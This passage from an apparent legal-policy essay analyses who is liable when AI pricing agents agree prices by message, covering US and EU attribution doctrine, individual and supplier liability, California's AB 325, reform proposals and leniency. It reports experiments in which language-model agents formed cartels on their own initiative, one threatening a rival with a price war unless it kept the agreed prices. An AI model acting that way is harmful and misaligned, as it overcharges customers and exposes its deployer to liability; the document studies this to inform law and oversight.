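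A customer may still struggle to get the messages. Under *Twombly*, a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement before the court lets the claimant search the defendants' files. Someone who sees only that two shops both charge $3.00 has no such facts, and the messages that would supply them are in the shops' own logs. Public authorities can demand documents during an investigation, but a private claimant may have to depend on a leak, a whistleblower, or a competitor that reports the deal.

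Messages are also much better evidence of the agreement than of the harm. A US court can find price fixing unlawful without measuring its effect, but a customer who wants damages has to show a loss. The natural way to measure that loss is against the price the sellers would have charged without the deal, which may already be high because of lawful tacit coordination. If real shops behaved like Neves and Bussmann's English-speaking agents, which charged less with messages than without, their customers could have clear written proof of a cartel but no overcharge to recover.

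## When the company running the agent is liable

If a court finds that two agents made a price agreement, customers who overpaid can't collect damages from a program. They have to show that the agreement legally counts as an act of the deployer, the company that uses the agent in its own business. Lawyers call this step attribution. Courts have long attributed the acts of employees and contractors to the companies they work for.

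### What a company answers for when people act

Under settled American law, a company can commit a crime through its staff. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railway's own conviction for illegal rebates that two of its traffic managers had given on sugar shipments. The statute expressly treated what staff did within the scope of their employment as the company's own act.

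The Sherman Act doesn't say whether a company is liable for what its employees do against its instructions, so a federal appeals court had to decide. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, asked their suppliers to help fund efforts to attract conventions. The hotels agreed to favour suppliers that paid and to buy less from those that didn't. Managers at one hotel twice told the employee who did its purchasing not to take part, but he threatened a supplier anyway because he was angry with the supplier's representative. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation*, Judge Browning (1972) upheld the conviction of the company that ran the hotel. Under this ruling, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their employment, even if it told them not to do it. General instructions weren't enough unless the company enforced them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

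*Hydrolevel* (1982), a civil case, added apparent authority as a basis for liability. A person has apparent authority when the way an organisation presents them leads outsiders to reasonably believe they can act for it. An engineering society wrote safety codes for boilers. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a manufacturer, arranged for the society to send a letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe. The US Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it.

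European courts are just as strict about employees. Wathelet (2015) reviews the earlier judgments in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet delivered on 3 December 2015*, which advised the Court of Justice on a later case. In *Musique Diffusion française* (1983), the Court held that a company can be liable for an infringement by someone with authority to act for it, even if its managers neither took part nor knew. In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), which concerned a bank employee who had gone to a meeting with competitors, the Court held that the bank could be liable without having authorized him to collude, since companies rarely send people to meetings with instructions to break the law.

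The rule can also cover self-employed representatives. In *voestalpine* (2015), a steel company's representative in Italy had joined a cartel. The EU's General Court held the company responsible without proof that it knew, because he acted in its name and for its benefit and bore none of the business risk. The company had engaged him only for Italy, so the court did not hold it responsible for what he did in other countries, and it cut the fine from €22 million to €7.5 million.

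### The test for independent contractors

The Court of Justice set a separate test for independent contractors in *VM Remonts* (2016). A Latvian town had asked for bids to supply food to its schools. One bidder set its own price and hired a law firm to help with the paperwork, and the firm passed the work to a subcontractor. The bidder did not know that the subcontractor was also preparing two competing bids. The subcontractor used the first bid as a template, and made the second about 5 percent cheaper and the third 5 percent cheaper than the second.

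In *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, Sanchez-Graells quotes the Court's answer. A company is liable for what an independent contractor does only if at least one of three conditions is met: the company directed or controlled the contractor; it knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor and meant to contribute to them; or it could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

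Wathelet had proposed a stricter rule, which the Court did not adopt. Once an authority proved that the contractor had broken competition law, the client would have been liable unless it could show that it didn't know about the breach and had taken every necessary precaution.

### From employees to programs

The argument for holding the company liable applies the rules for employees to the agent. Whatever an employee does within the authority the company has given them counts as the company's act, even if its managers don't know about it. The company gave the agent authority to set its prices and write to other businesses, so under this argument any price the agent agrees with a rival is the company's agreement.

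A shop that gives an agent control of its prices and an ordinary email account has probably given it that authority, even if the owner expected it to write only to suppliers. The employee in Portland did the hotel's purchasing, and his threat to a supplier counted as part of that work even though his managers had forbidden it. An agent that fixes prices because it was prompted to seek profit is more clearly working for the company than he was, since he acted partly out of spite.

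It is harder to decide whether the company is liable when its agent's only job is to reorder stock. If that agent offers a competitor a price floor, it is bargaining over something outside its job, much like the steel company's representative outside Italy. In the United States, the company might still be liable under apparent authority, since the offer comes from the shop's own email address. But the recipient may be another program, and it's unclear whether a program can "reasonably believe" anything, while the customers who would sue never saw the message.

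Under settled law, a company can be liable for an employee's price agreement even if its managers didn't know about it. But in all of those cases the employee knew, whereas no human acting for the company knows about an agreement that its agent made without instructions.

### Tool or legal agent

Courts made these rules for people, and American law doesn't treat a program as a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, states in comment e to section 1.04 that a computer program can't be a legal agent because it is an instrument of the person who uses it. A deployer could therefore argue that its program isn't an employee, so nothing the program writes can fall within the scope of employment.

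This argument gives the deployer little protection, because a company is normally responsible for its own tools. The same comment adds that a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences for its user as any other instrument's, even if nobody anticipated it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested in its defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

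*Moffatt* is weaker support than it looks. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal found the airline liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so an airline that had taken such care might have won. The customer also didn't need to prove that anyone intended to mislead him.

Intent is hard to establish under the tool theory. When an employee fixes a price, the company is responsible for the act and is treated as knowing what the employee knew. The company can also be responsible for what a tool does, but a tool has no knowledge to attribute to the company, so it can't provide a "conscious commitment" if courts take that phrase literally.

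The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The programs had traded without human involvement, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the extreme price as a precaution and hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won.

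The majority relied on the program being deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. A language-model agent is different in that nobody writes a line telling it to accept price floors, and the person who writes its prompt may know only that it should make money. If a court looked only at what that person knew, the deployer would win nearly every case about an agreement it hadn't told the agent to make, and would be safest if nobody read the messages.

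In *Quoine*, the trades counted as contracts whether or not anyone knew about them at the time. The programmer's knowledge mattered only in deciding whether B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake. A court could separate the questions in a cartel case in a similar way. Messages sent with the company's authority would be enough to establish the agreement, and what people at the company knew would affect only how severely to punish the company. This seems the best solution, although *Quoine* is a contract case from another legal system and no cartel judgment has yet taken this approach.

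The problem is smaller in the EU. Article 101 applies to "undertakings", which the EU courts understand as economic units made up of people and assets. A pricing program belongs to the unit that uses it, whether or not it resembles an employee. According to Lexgo, the European Commission says in its guidelines on agreements between competitors that an algorithm remains under the firm's control, so the firm is liable even if the algorithm informed its actions. The guidelines reflect how the Commission would argue a case, but they don't bind the Court of Justice.

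The contractor test could still apply if a shop buys pricing as a service, because the supplier running the agent is a separate business. But the shop often writes the prompt, sets the limits and can switch the agent off, which looks like the direction or control that the first condition of *VM Remonts* requires. If the shop can do none of these things, its position is closer to that of the Latvian bidder.

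### What the authorities have said

Competition authorities have shown little sympathy for companies that blame the software. In his May 2026 speech, Glad warned that "The model did it" is "the beginning of the next question", not compliance. He also stressed that he wasn't making new legal doctrine, and his remarks about intent don't cover an owner who only asked the agent to make a profit.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. This guidance concerns consumer law, under which a business can be liable for misleading customers even if it has made no agreement with anyone. But it suggests that the authority would reject the argument that a program is nobody's employee.

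In a background paper for a meeting of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Thiemann (2025) notes that agents blur the line between tool and actor, which makes it hard to say who is accountable. The paper reports an earlier OECD recommendation to ask whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented what its algorithm did. Responsibility might then depend less on intent and more on how the firm designed and supervised the system. Under this test, a careful firm could escape liability, which the rules for employees don't generally allow.

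A court can't refuse to decide a case because the defendant used new technology. It would begin with the existing rules for employees, contractors and tools. Anthropic concluded from its office marketplace that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", but this is true only of rules written specially for such models.

### One deal, four owners

Suppose the two lemonade firms' agents agree by email to charge 8 instead of the competitive price of 6. If each firm sells 600 units per period at 8, buyers overpay by 2,400 per period. The firms together gain only 800, because they sell less at the higher price. In the United States, the buyers could claim three times their loss, or 7,200 per period, and could collect all of it from either firm.

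The owner of one firm gave its agent authority to set prices and send email. The table shows the likely result for that firm, depending on what the owner did.

| The owner | US civil law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the deal | Liable (settled) | Liable (settled) |
| Found out and let it run | Liable (nearly settled) | Liable (nearly settled) |
| Should have foreseen it | Probably liable (inference) | Probably liable, with a fine (inference) |
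| Forbade it and monitored the agent | Uncertain, leaning towards liable (inference) | Probably an infringement, but a fine is doubtful (inference) |

A company that tells its agent to fix prices with a rival is as liable as if its staff had written the messages. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes such conduct as unambiguously illegal. The only difference here is that the agent also negotiates the agreement, on the company's orders.

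Now suppose the owner didn't ask for the deal but reads the messages in the third week, likes the profits and does nothing. From then on, the owner is knowingly charging 8 because of the deal. EU case law already covers this kind of silence. Wathelet quotes a 2015 judgment under which a party encourages an infringement to continue if it tacitly approves of the unlawful plan and neither publicly distances itself from it nor reports it. An American court would probably find a conscious commitment as well. The owner might still dispute liability for the first two weeks, before anyone knew.

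In the third version, the owner writes "do whatever it takes" in the prompt, leaves email open to everyone and never looks at the messages. The two legal systems reach their probable answer in different ways. Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit carelessness, so an American claimant has to persuade the court that the agent's messages count as the company's, not just that the owner should have foreseen the deal. If the messages do count as the company's, it doesn't matter whether the owner could have foreseen the deal, just as it didn't for the hotel. If the court requires a human to have intended the agreement, the company wins however careless the owner was.

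Carelessness matters more in the EU, where negligence is enough for a fine. Running an agent on such a prompt without supervision looks negligent. Even if a court treated the agent as an outside contractor, the owner might well meet the third condition of *VM Remonts* by foreseeing the risk and accepting it.

The hardest case is a careful owner who forbids any talk with competitors about prices, has software check the messages and reads whatever it flags, but whose agent agrees a price in hints that neither the software nor the owner notices. Under the American rule for employees, the firm is still liable, because the hotel company was convicted even though its managers had forbidden the boycott. Browning's remark about enforcing instructions could allow a defence if the enforcement matched the risk. But the remark is a single sentence, and it would be unwise to rely on it when the general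 rule he laid down has no such exception.

In the EU, the agreement would probably still count as the company's, as it would if a disobedient employee had made it. But a fine requires fault. When an employee colludes, the employee's own intention can make the infringement intentional. A program has no intention in the ordinary legal sense, so a person would have to be at fault, and a careful owner may not be. Wathelet's rejected proposal is still a useful guide to what care might involve: choosing the contractor and defining its tasks properly, supervising the work, and publicly objecting to an infringement or reporting it as soon as the company learns of it.

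### Liability without fault

The cases of the last two owners raise the question of whether liability should be strict or based on fault. Strict liability would make a deployer pay for its agent's cartel even if it had taken reasonable care, while a fault rule would make it pay only if it hadn't. The rules for employees are close to strict liability, since a company can't avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised its staff well.

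Browning defended the rule for employees mainly as a deterrent, and most of his reasons apply even more strongly to agents. Cartel offences are usually committed for profit, which the company keeps. The responsible individual is hard to find in a large business, and if agents reach an agreement without being instructed to, there may be no such individual, so only liability for the company can deter anyone. Browning also thought that staff under pressure to maximise profit were unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey the law. Similarly, monitoring hardly lowered the prices of GPT-4.1 sellers in the auction experiment once their prompt included a threat to replace sellers with poor margins.

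Suppose an agent with open email has a 10 percent chance per year of joining a cartel that would cost customers $50,000. Monitoring costs $2,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 percent. Customers' expected annual loss falls from $5,000 to $1,000, so monitoring is worthwhile. Under both liability rules, the company has a reason to monitor, assuming it must pay for the full loss whenever it is liable.

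But suppose open email earns the company only $2,500 a year more than letting the agent write only to approved suppliers, which carries no risk. Under a fault rule, the company leaves email open because it still gains $500 after paying $2,000 for monitoring. Its customers bear the expected loss of $1,000. Under strict liability, the company must cover that loss too, so it would lose $500 a year by keeping email open and would close the channel. Closing it is the better result because monitoring and the expected loss together cost $3,000, which is more than the channel earns. A fault rule could reach the same result only if courts treated open email itself as careless, and they can't easily judge what each channel is worth to each business.

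Many cartels go undetected, so a company that owed only its customers' losses would pay less than the full loss on average. Triple damages make up the difference if customers recover one time in three. If they recover more often, the company pays more on average than the harm it caused, which could also discourage companies from running useful agents.

Fairness is the main argument for a fault rule. Wathelet reasoned that cartel penalties are severe and should therefore be personal, and he rejected automatic liability for whatever an outside contractor does. A small shop that followed all the official advice and still had to pay triple damages would have a reasonable complaint. Its customers would have a stronger complaint if they had to bear the loss, because they didn't choose the agent, write its prompt or have any way to read its messages.

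The two complaints are compatible if compensation and punishment follow different rules. A deployer could repay what customers lost regardless of fault, and pay fines or extra damages only if someone at the company was careless or worse. EU law could get fairly close to this, because private claimants there recover their loss and fines require intention or negligence. American judges have less freedom because triple damages are mandatory. They might be tempted to protect a blameless company by finding that there was no agreement, which would leave its customers with nothing. Congress would have to change the law to let judges award customers only what they lost.

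Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it can already investigate a market and remedy problems caused by coordination without first establishing whether the businesses had an understanding. It could presumably restrict how sellers' agents communicate without proving that any owner did wrong. Such an investigation can improve future prices but doesn't compensate customers for past overcharges.

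### What a company can now foresee

Under any rule based on fault, each published experiment makes it harder to claim that nobody could have expected a cartel. The CMA warned in March 2026 that agents could learn to coordinate without explicit instruction, citing Fish and colleagues' experiment among others. In July, France's Autorité de la concurrence included algorithmic collusion among the risks of online commerce by AI agents (*Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*). The European Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has called for "serious reflections" on agents that collude on their own initiative, according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*.

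These warnings also weaken a criticism of the *VM Remonts* test. Sanchez-Graells argues that a client could never reasonably foresee a contractor's secret collusion. The Court took the idea of foreseeability from a case about a company that had attended cartel meetings and so could see what the others were planning. A client that attends no meetings lacks that information, and in his view any duty to foresee the contractor's conduct is pure speculation. That is a fair point about a law firm's subcontractor, but a company that deploys a language model can read how the same model behaved in a simulated market, or test it before using it.

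How much the company should have foreseen still depends on the model and the set-up. An owner who gave Claude Opus 5 an aggressive profit goal and open email would struggle to argue that a cartel was unforeseeable, given that model's record in the Arena. An owner who chose Opus 5.5 could point to its refusals there. Many of the experiments also involve agents that don't communicate, and a company could know from these that agents tend to match prices without knowing that they will negotiate a deal by email. A court is unlikely to expect the owner of a single kiosk to follow the research as closely as an airline's pricing department does, but it might expect both to read official guidance.

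A fault rule based on foreseeability can discourage companies from testing their agents. The CMA advises companies to consider stress-testing prompts, and Jain and Kiran want companies to run many simulations with different wordings before they deploy a pricing agent. A company that does this and sees its agents collude has created written evidence that it foresaw the risk. If it then fixes the problem imperfectly, it may be worse off in court than a competitor that never tested. Judges can reduce this disincentive by treating the failure to test as careless in itself. Strict liability removes it, because the company is liable for every cartel its agent joins whether or not it foresaw the risk, so finding the problem early can only help it.

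## Liability of individuals, model developers and software suppliers

Even if the deployer is liable for its agent's cartel, others may be liable too. They include the people at the company who wrote the prompt or could have read the messages, the developer that trained the model, and often a separate software supplier that built a pricing product around it. Most of the legal tests for their liability depend on what they knew.

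### A manager who wrote "maximise profit"

In the United States, a person who fixes prices can be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). A conviction requires intent under *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978). In that case, makers of gypsum board had checked with one another what prices they were offering particular customers. The trial judge told the jury that the law presumed the makers intended any effect these exchanges had on prices. The US Supreme Court rejected that instruction and held that recklessness and negligence "have no place" in judging such business decisions. But a defendant who knew the probable effect on prices can be guilty without wanting it, at least if it occurred.

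According to a footnote, conspirators generally must intend both to agree and to achieve the agreement's purpose. A manager who wrote only "maximise profit" and never saw the messages did not intend to agree with anyone. She may have been careless to leave email open, but carelessness does not meet the intent requirement.

A manager's position changes if she reads the message log. If she finds that her agent has made a price agreement and tells it to continue, she is in much the same position as the defendant in *United States v. Thomas J. Gillen* (1979). The trial court found that Gillen "knew and approved of" agreements that another man had reached at meetings. An appeals court upheld his conviction because, in a price-fixing case, it was enough that he had knowingly joined the conspiracy.

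A shop owner who reads about her agent's price agreement and does nothing has a better defence than one who approves it, because knowing about a conspiracy isn't the same as joining it. But she controls the agent, and her shop charges the agreed price every day she leaves the agent running. A jury could easily infer that she chose to take part.

Prosecutors would still have to identify the shop owner's co-conspirator. If the other shop's owner knows nothing, she is the only human who has agreed to anything, and a criminal court probably would not accept a program as the other conspirator. This difficulty mostly disappears once both owners know of the deal and keep to it.

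A manager who deliberately avoids learning that her pricing agent is colluding may still be treated as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that wilful blindness counts as knowledge when the defendant believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A manager who gets an alert that her agent is discussing prices with a rival, and then turns off the alerts, probably meets this test. A manager who never opens the log because she is busy doesn't meet it. This is probably true even if she has read that a model formed cartels in simulations, since that doesn't mean she believes her own agent has formed one.

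Prosecutors may have to prove more to a jury than the law requires. MLex's *Juries in US criminal antitrust cases want to see intent* quotes a Justice Department official who said that the government needn't prove consciousness of guilt, "but the jury wants to know that".

In *Gypsum*, the Court required intent partly because it worried that businesses would otherwise avoid useful conduct close to the legal line. It contrasted this with food safety, where extra caution does no harm. Caution about an agent's messages to competitors is more like food safety, since a shop loses very little if its agent never discusses prices with them. This supports strict civil rules, but hardly justifies imprisoning people who knew nothing about the agreement.

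Britain's cartel offence, which carries up to five years in prison, applies to an individual who agrees with another person that at least two businesses will fix prices, limit supply, divide a market or rig bids. For conduct since April 2014, prosecutors have not had to prove dishonesty, but they must still prove an agreement between people. A manager whose agent made the deal has not agreed anything with another person, and it isn't clear that reading the log of the agents' messages and saying nothing would change that.

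Disqualification is a greater risk for a careless British director. If a company breaks competition law, a court can ban an unfit director from running companies for up to 15 years, and in judging fitness it can consider whether the director ought to have known of the breach. Hiding the agents' log could also lead to a fine. Britain's competition authority recently imposed its first civil penalties on individuals for concealing evidence during an inspection, Morrison Foerster reports.

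### When a supplier becomes part of the cartel

A business can be liable for a cartel in a market where it sells nothing. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, worked for makers of plastic additives. It organised and attended their cartel meetings, gave them sales data, offered to mediate between them and encouraged them to compromise. The European Commission imposed two fines of €174,000 each.

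The Court ruled against the consultancy. It found that nothing in the treaty limits the ban to sellers in the affected market, and that such a limit would leave authorities unable to stop a business that actively helps a cartel. The Court's adviser had disagreed. Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl Issues Opinion on Liability of Cartel Facilitators* summarises his view that a firm outside the cartel's market and neighbouring markets can't be liable for helping it.

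The Commission must prove that the facilitator intended to contribute to the members' common aims. It must also prove that the facilitator knew what they were doing or planning, or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk.

Liability requires intent, which protects most model developers. Anthropic can foresee that some customers' agents will fix prices, since it has published an experiment in which agents did so. But selling a general-purpose model doesn't mean it intends to help a cartel.

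A software supplier is more exposed to liability. Suppose it runs the agents of several competing shops and reads messages in which they agree on a price floor. If it then improves the product so that the agents notice undercutting sooner, it is helping to monitor the price agreement, much as AC-Treuhand did. If it does nothing, the case is less clear, because AC-Treuhand was active. But silence can count as approval in EU law, so the Commission might compare reading the messages to sitting through a cartel meeting without objecting.

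### Why a shared model isn't a shared plan

American courts can also treat a software supplier as the hub of a conspiracy. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that hotels in Atlantic City had fixed prices through a common pricing platform. According to the complaint, the hotels gave the platform current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, understood that their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations very often. The decision only allows the case to continue, as Glad stressed in a September speech that Morrison Foerster describes.

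Under a shared plan, each shop charges a high price because it expects the other to do the same. Two shops that merely run the same language model do not set their prices on that basis, though the model may lead them to similar prices.

The difference between sharing a model and sharing a plan matters because a few developers dominate the market. In its *Opinion 26-A-05*, the Autorité de la concurrence estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Even if they split that share equally, at about 28 percent each, two sellers choosing independently in those proportions would pick the same one of the three nearly a quarter of the time. If a shared model counted as a shared plan, many sellers that had never been in contact would count as members of a cartel.

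### Is a colluding agent a defective product?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive covers software and doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

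But the directive doesn't cover a cartel overcharge. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and "pure economic loss" doesn't by itself lead to liability. A customer who paid $3.00 instead of $2.50 has lost only money. A business that overpaid couldn't use the directive in any case, because it compensates only individuals. The limit on pure economic loss also affects owners whose agents lose them money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

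The directive does not affect other claims, so customers can still sue the cartel members under competition law. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In October, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

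### California's AB 325

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, amends the Cartwright Act, the state's cartel law. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law applies to every industry and prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits using or distributing one and coercing someone else to adopt a price it recommends. "Distribute" includes selling, licensing and offering subscriptions, so the law covers suppliers as well as their customers.

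If two shops' agents agree on a price floor by email but each shop has its own software, AB 325 probably doesn't apply, because the shops share no algorithm. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, also reads the law as limited to shared tools. A claimant could reply that the law's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers "any methodology", including a rule to match rivals' prices but never go below $2.15. But almost every price cartel has such a rule, so under this reading nearly every cartel would be using a common pricing algorithm.

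If both agents run on the same model, that model better fits the definition of a common pricing algorithm. The claimant must still prove conspiracy or coercion. If the agents' messages amount to a conspiracy, the Cartwright Act prohibited it even before the amendment. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may therefore add few new violations.

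The ban on coercion could matter more, since it doesn't require an agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 once threatened a competitor with a price war unless it returned to the agreed prices. If two real shops shared a model that recommended those prices, a claimant could call such a threat coercion. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* notes that the statute doesn't define "coercion". According to Perkins Coie, the legislative history gives examples such as financial penalties and hiding a seller's listings. A court might hesitate to include a threat to cut prices, because competition law normally encourages price cuts.

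Under AB 325, a complaint under the Cartwright Act now has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to rule out independent action. This provision has little to do with algorithms, but it is probably the bill's most useful one for customers, because it helps those who can see two shops' prices but not their messages. They still have to allege more than matching prices, and a federal court hearing the case might apply its own, stricter rules on complaints.

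An earlier draft of the California law would have covered far more companies. According to the State Assembly's analysis, it would have banned distributing a common algorithm with the intent that customers use it to set prices, as well as some uses by people who "should know" certain facts about the algorithm. The enacted text replaced both bans with provisions on conspiracy and coercion, so a supplier that was merely careless is less likely to be liable.

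### Other laws that reach suppliers

Most other new American laws cover only rental housing, where RealPage's software prompted the debate. The descriptions below draw on Perkins Coie and Greenberg Traurig, and the description of the federal bill draws on Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

| Law or bill | Market | What it does |
|---|---|---|
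| New York S.7882, in force | Rental housing | Forbids helping landlords agree not to compete, if done knowingly or recklessly |
| Connecticut HB 8002, in force | Rental housing | Forbids setting rents with software that uses competitors' non-public data |
| New Jersey FAIR Act, from July 2027 | Rental housing | Forbids certain coordination of rents, including through algorithms |
| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, a federal bill | All markets | Presumes an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm |

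New York's law requires only recklessness, a lower standard than the one in *Gypsum*. A developer of rent-setting software has challenged the law as a restriction on free speech. Several bills in other states would also prohibit service providers from facilitating agreements between landlords, according to Consumer Reports' *How U.S. States are Tackling Algorithmic Pricing*.

None of these measures is written for separate agents that negotiate by message. The federal bill, which is before a Senate committee, might come closest. Agents that tell each other their planned prices are sharing sensitive information, but a court would have to decide whether an agent's email counts as sharing "through a pricing algorithm".

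### Four proposals for reform

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes banning pricing programs that have certain properties, even if there was no agreement. Researchers would simulate markets, compare programs that end up with high prices with programs that compete, and identify how they differ. A likely candidate for a ban is a rule that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting it. An authority could then inspect a company's code, or feed the program made-up market data and see what prices it sets.

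Inspecting a language model's code won't reveal much about how it sets prices, because nobody has written down its pricing rule and a sentence in the prompt can change it. Feeding the model data and observing its prices is more promising, but Tran and Yu's forced price cuts show that choosing a threshold would be hard. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's cut, but so does an ordinary shop with a price-match guarantee.

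For agents that can send messages, the law could ban those that would make or accept price agreements with competitors. An authority could test an agent by posing as a rival, proposing a price floor and seeing how the agent responds. Legitimate businesses don't need agents that accept such proposals, so the ban would burden them very little.

Another proposal is a duty to test agents before use. Jain and Kiran support such tests, and also want companies to disclose their prompts and regulators to create safe harbours that protect truly independent decisions from liability. The main objection to testing is that a clean result may be weak evidence that an agent won't collude. If an agent joins a cartel in 5 percent of simulated years, it has a 54 percent chance of getting through 12 simulated years without joining one. A company would need to simulate 59 years to have a 95 percent chance of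 seeing at least one cartel.

Few small shops could afford 59 long simulations, but a software supplier could run them once for hundreds of customers who use the same prompt, which is a good reason to place most of the duty to test on suppliers. Companies should disclose prompts only to the authority, because a competitor that knows an agent's prompt can predict its behaviour better and so coordinate with it more easily. A safe harbour should protect a company from fines but not from repaying its customers, who lose just as much from a cartel whose members passed their tests.

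A duty to keep message logs has fewer drawbacks. A simulated year in Vending-Bench takes up to 6,000 messages, or about 12 megabytes at 2,000 characters each, so storage would cost almost nothing. The obvious retention period in the United States is at least four years, the usual time limit for a private antitrust claim. Companies would also have to keep prompts and model versions, because nobody could rerun the agent later without them.

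Companies may object that the duty to keep logs forces them to store suppliers' trade secrets and evidence against themselves. Limiting access to the authorities and the courts would address much of the concern about trade secrets. The concern about evidence is a reason to apply the duty to every company, because if logging were voluntary, a company that kept its logs could be worse off in court than one that deleted them every night.

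The final proposal is to presume that a deployer is liable if its agent accepted a deal, unless the deployer can show that it took proper precautions. This resembles the rule that Wathelet suggested for contractors. Customers wouldn't have to prove what happened inside a company whose records they can't see. But the presumption could weaken American civil law if courts would otherwise hold deployers strictly liable, because deployers could then avoid liability by showing that they took precautions.

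If a presumption applied whenever an agent received a proposal, it could also catch companies that did nothing wrong, because a rival can send a proposal to anybody. It should therefore require an acceptance in words or clear evidence that the agent acted on the offer. It should also apply only in civil cases. In *Gypsum*, the US Supreme Court refused to let a jury presume criminal intent from an effect on prices, and presuming it from a program's messages would raise much the same objection.

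The duty to keep logs seems the best of the four to start with. It is cheap, and a presumption that depends on what an agent wrote is of little use if the company has deleted the messages.

### Amnesty for a cartel nobody knows about

Leniency programmes rely on cartel members knowing what they have done and fearing that another member will confess first. Owners who don't know that their agents have agreed on prices don't have that fear and aren't aware of anything to confess.

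That could change as soon as one of them reads the logs. In his September speech, Glad urged companies to ask for a leniency "marker", which reserves their place in line, at the first sign of trouble, before they finish investigating. He also noted that knowledge about a pricing tool may be spread among engineers, vendors and executives. This means more people could report an agreement, including a software supplier's staff, who may be able to see messages from both sides. Amnesty could therefore go to the company that monitors its agent best.

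In the United States, however, the Justice Department requires a company that seeks leniency to admit to a criminal violation. If no person intended the agreement, there may be no crime to admit. The company then has little need for criminal amnesty, but it also loses a civil benefit. A company that receives leniency and cooperates with the victims normally pays them only the actual overcharge on its own sales, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel.

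Congress could offer that benefit to the first company that reports an uninstructed agreement, without requiring it to admit a crime. The company should have to end the agreement, hand over its logs and repay its own customers. Otherwise an owner could let the cartel run for a profitable year and then claim to have just discovered it. Dated logs of who opened which messages would help expose a false claim.

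### Who would pay

Suppose two shops buy pricing agents from the same software supplier. One agent runs on a model from developer X and the other on a model from developer Y. The agents agree by message to sell water for $2.15 a bottle instead of the $1.80 that competition would have led to. Each shop sells 10,000 bottles before anyone notices, so customers overpay by $7,000 in total.

The table shows the likely outcome in a civil case in the United States or the EU, assuming that courts attribute the agents' messages to the shops.

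| | Nobody knew | The supplier read the messages and kept quiet | The supplier told the agents to avoid price wars with its other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two shops | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The software supplier | Not liable | Uncertain | Probably liable |
| Developers X and Y | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

In the United States, the customers could claim $21,000 plus legal fees and collect all of it from either shop. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that a company that pays such damages can't make the other conspirators contribute. If the supplier is also liable, the customers would probably pursue it first, since it is likely to have more money than the shops. In the EU, the customers would recover the $7,000 plus interest, and whoever paid could claim a share back from the others.

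The shops might try to recover their losses from the supplier, and the supplier from the developers. Their success would depend mainly on their contracts, and software contracts often cap such claims.

If the first shop reads its logs, reports the deal and qualifies for the reduced damages, it would pay $3,500, the overcharge on its own sales. The second shop would be liable for the remaining $17,500, although its owner knew no more about the deal than the first shop's owner did before reading the logs. If neither owner reads the logs and nobody else reports the deal, the customers will probably bear the whole $7,000 overcharge.
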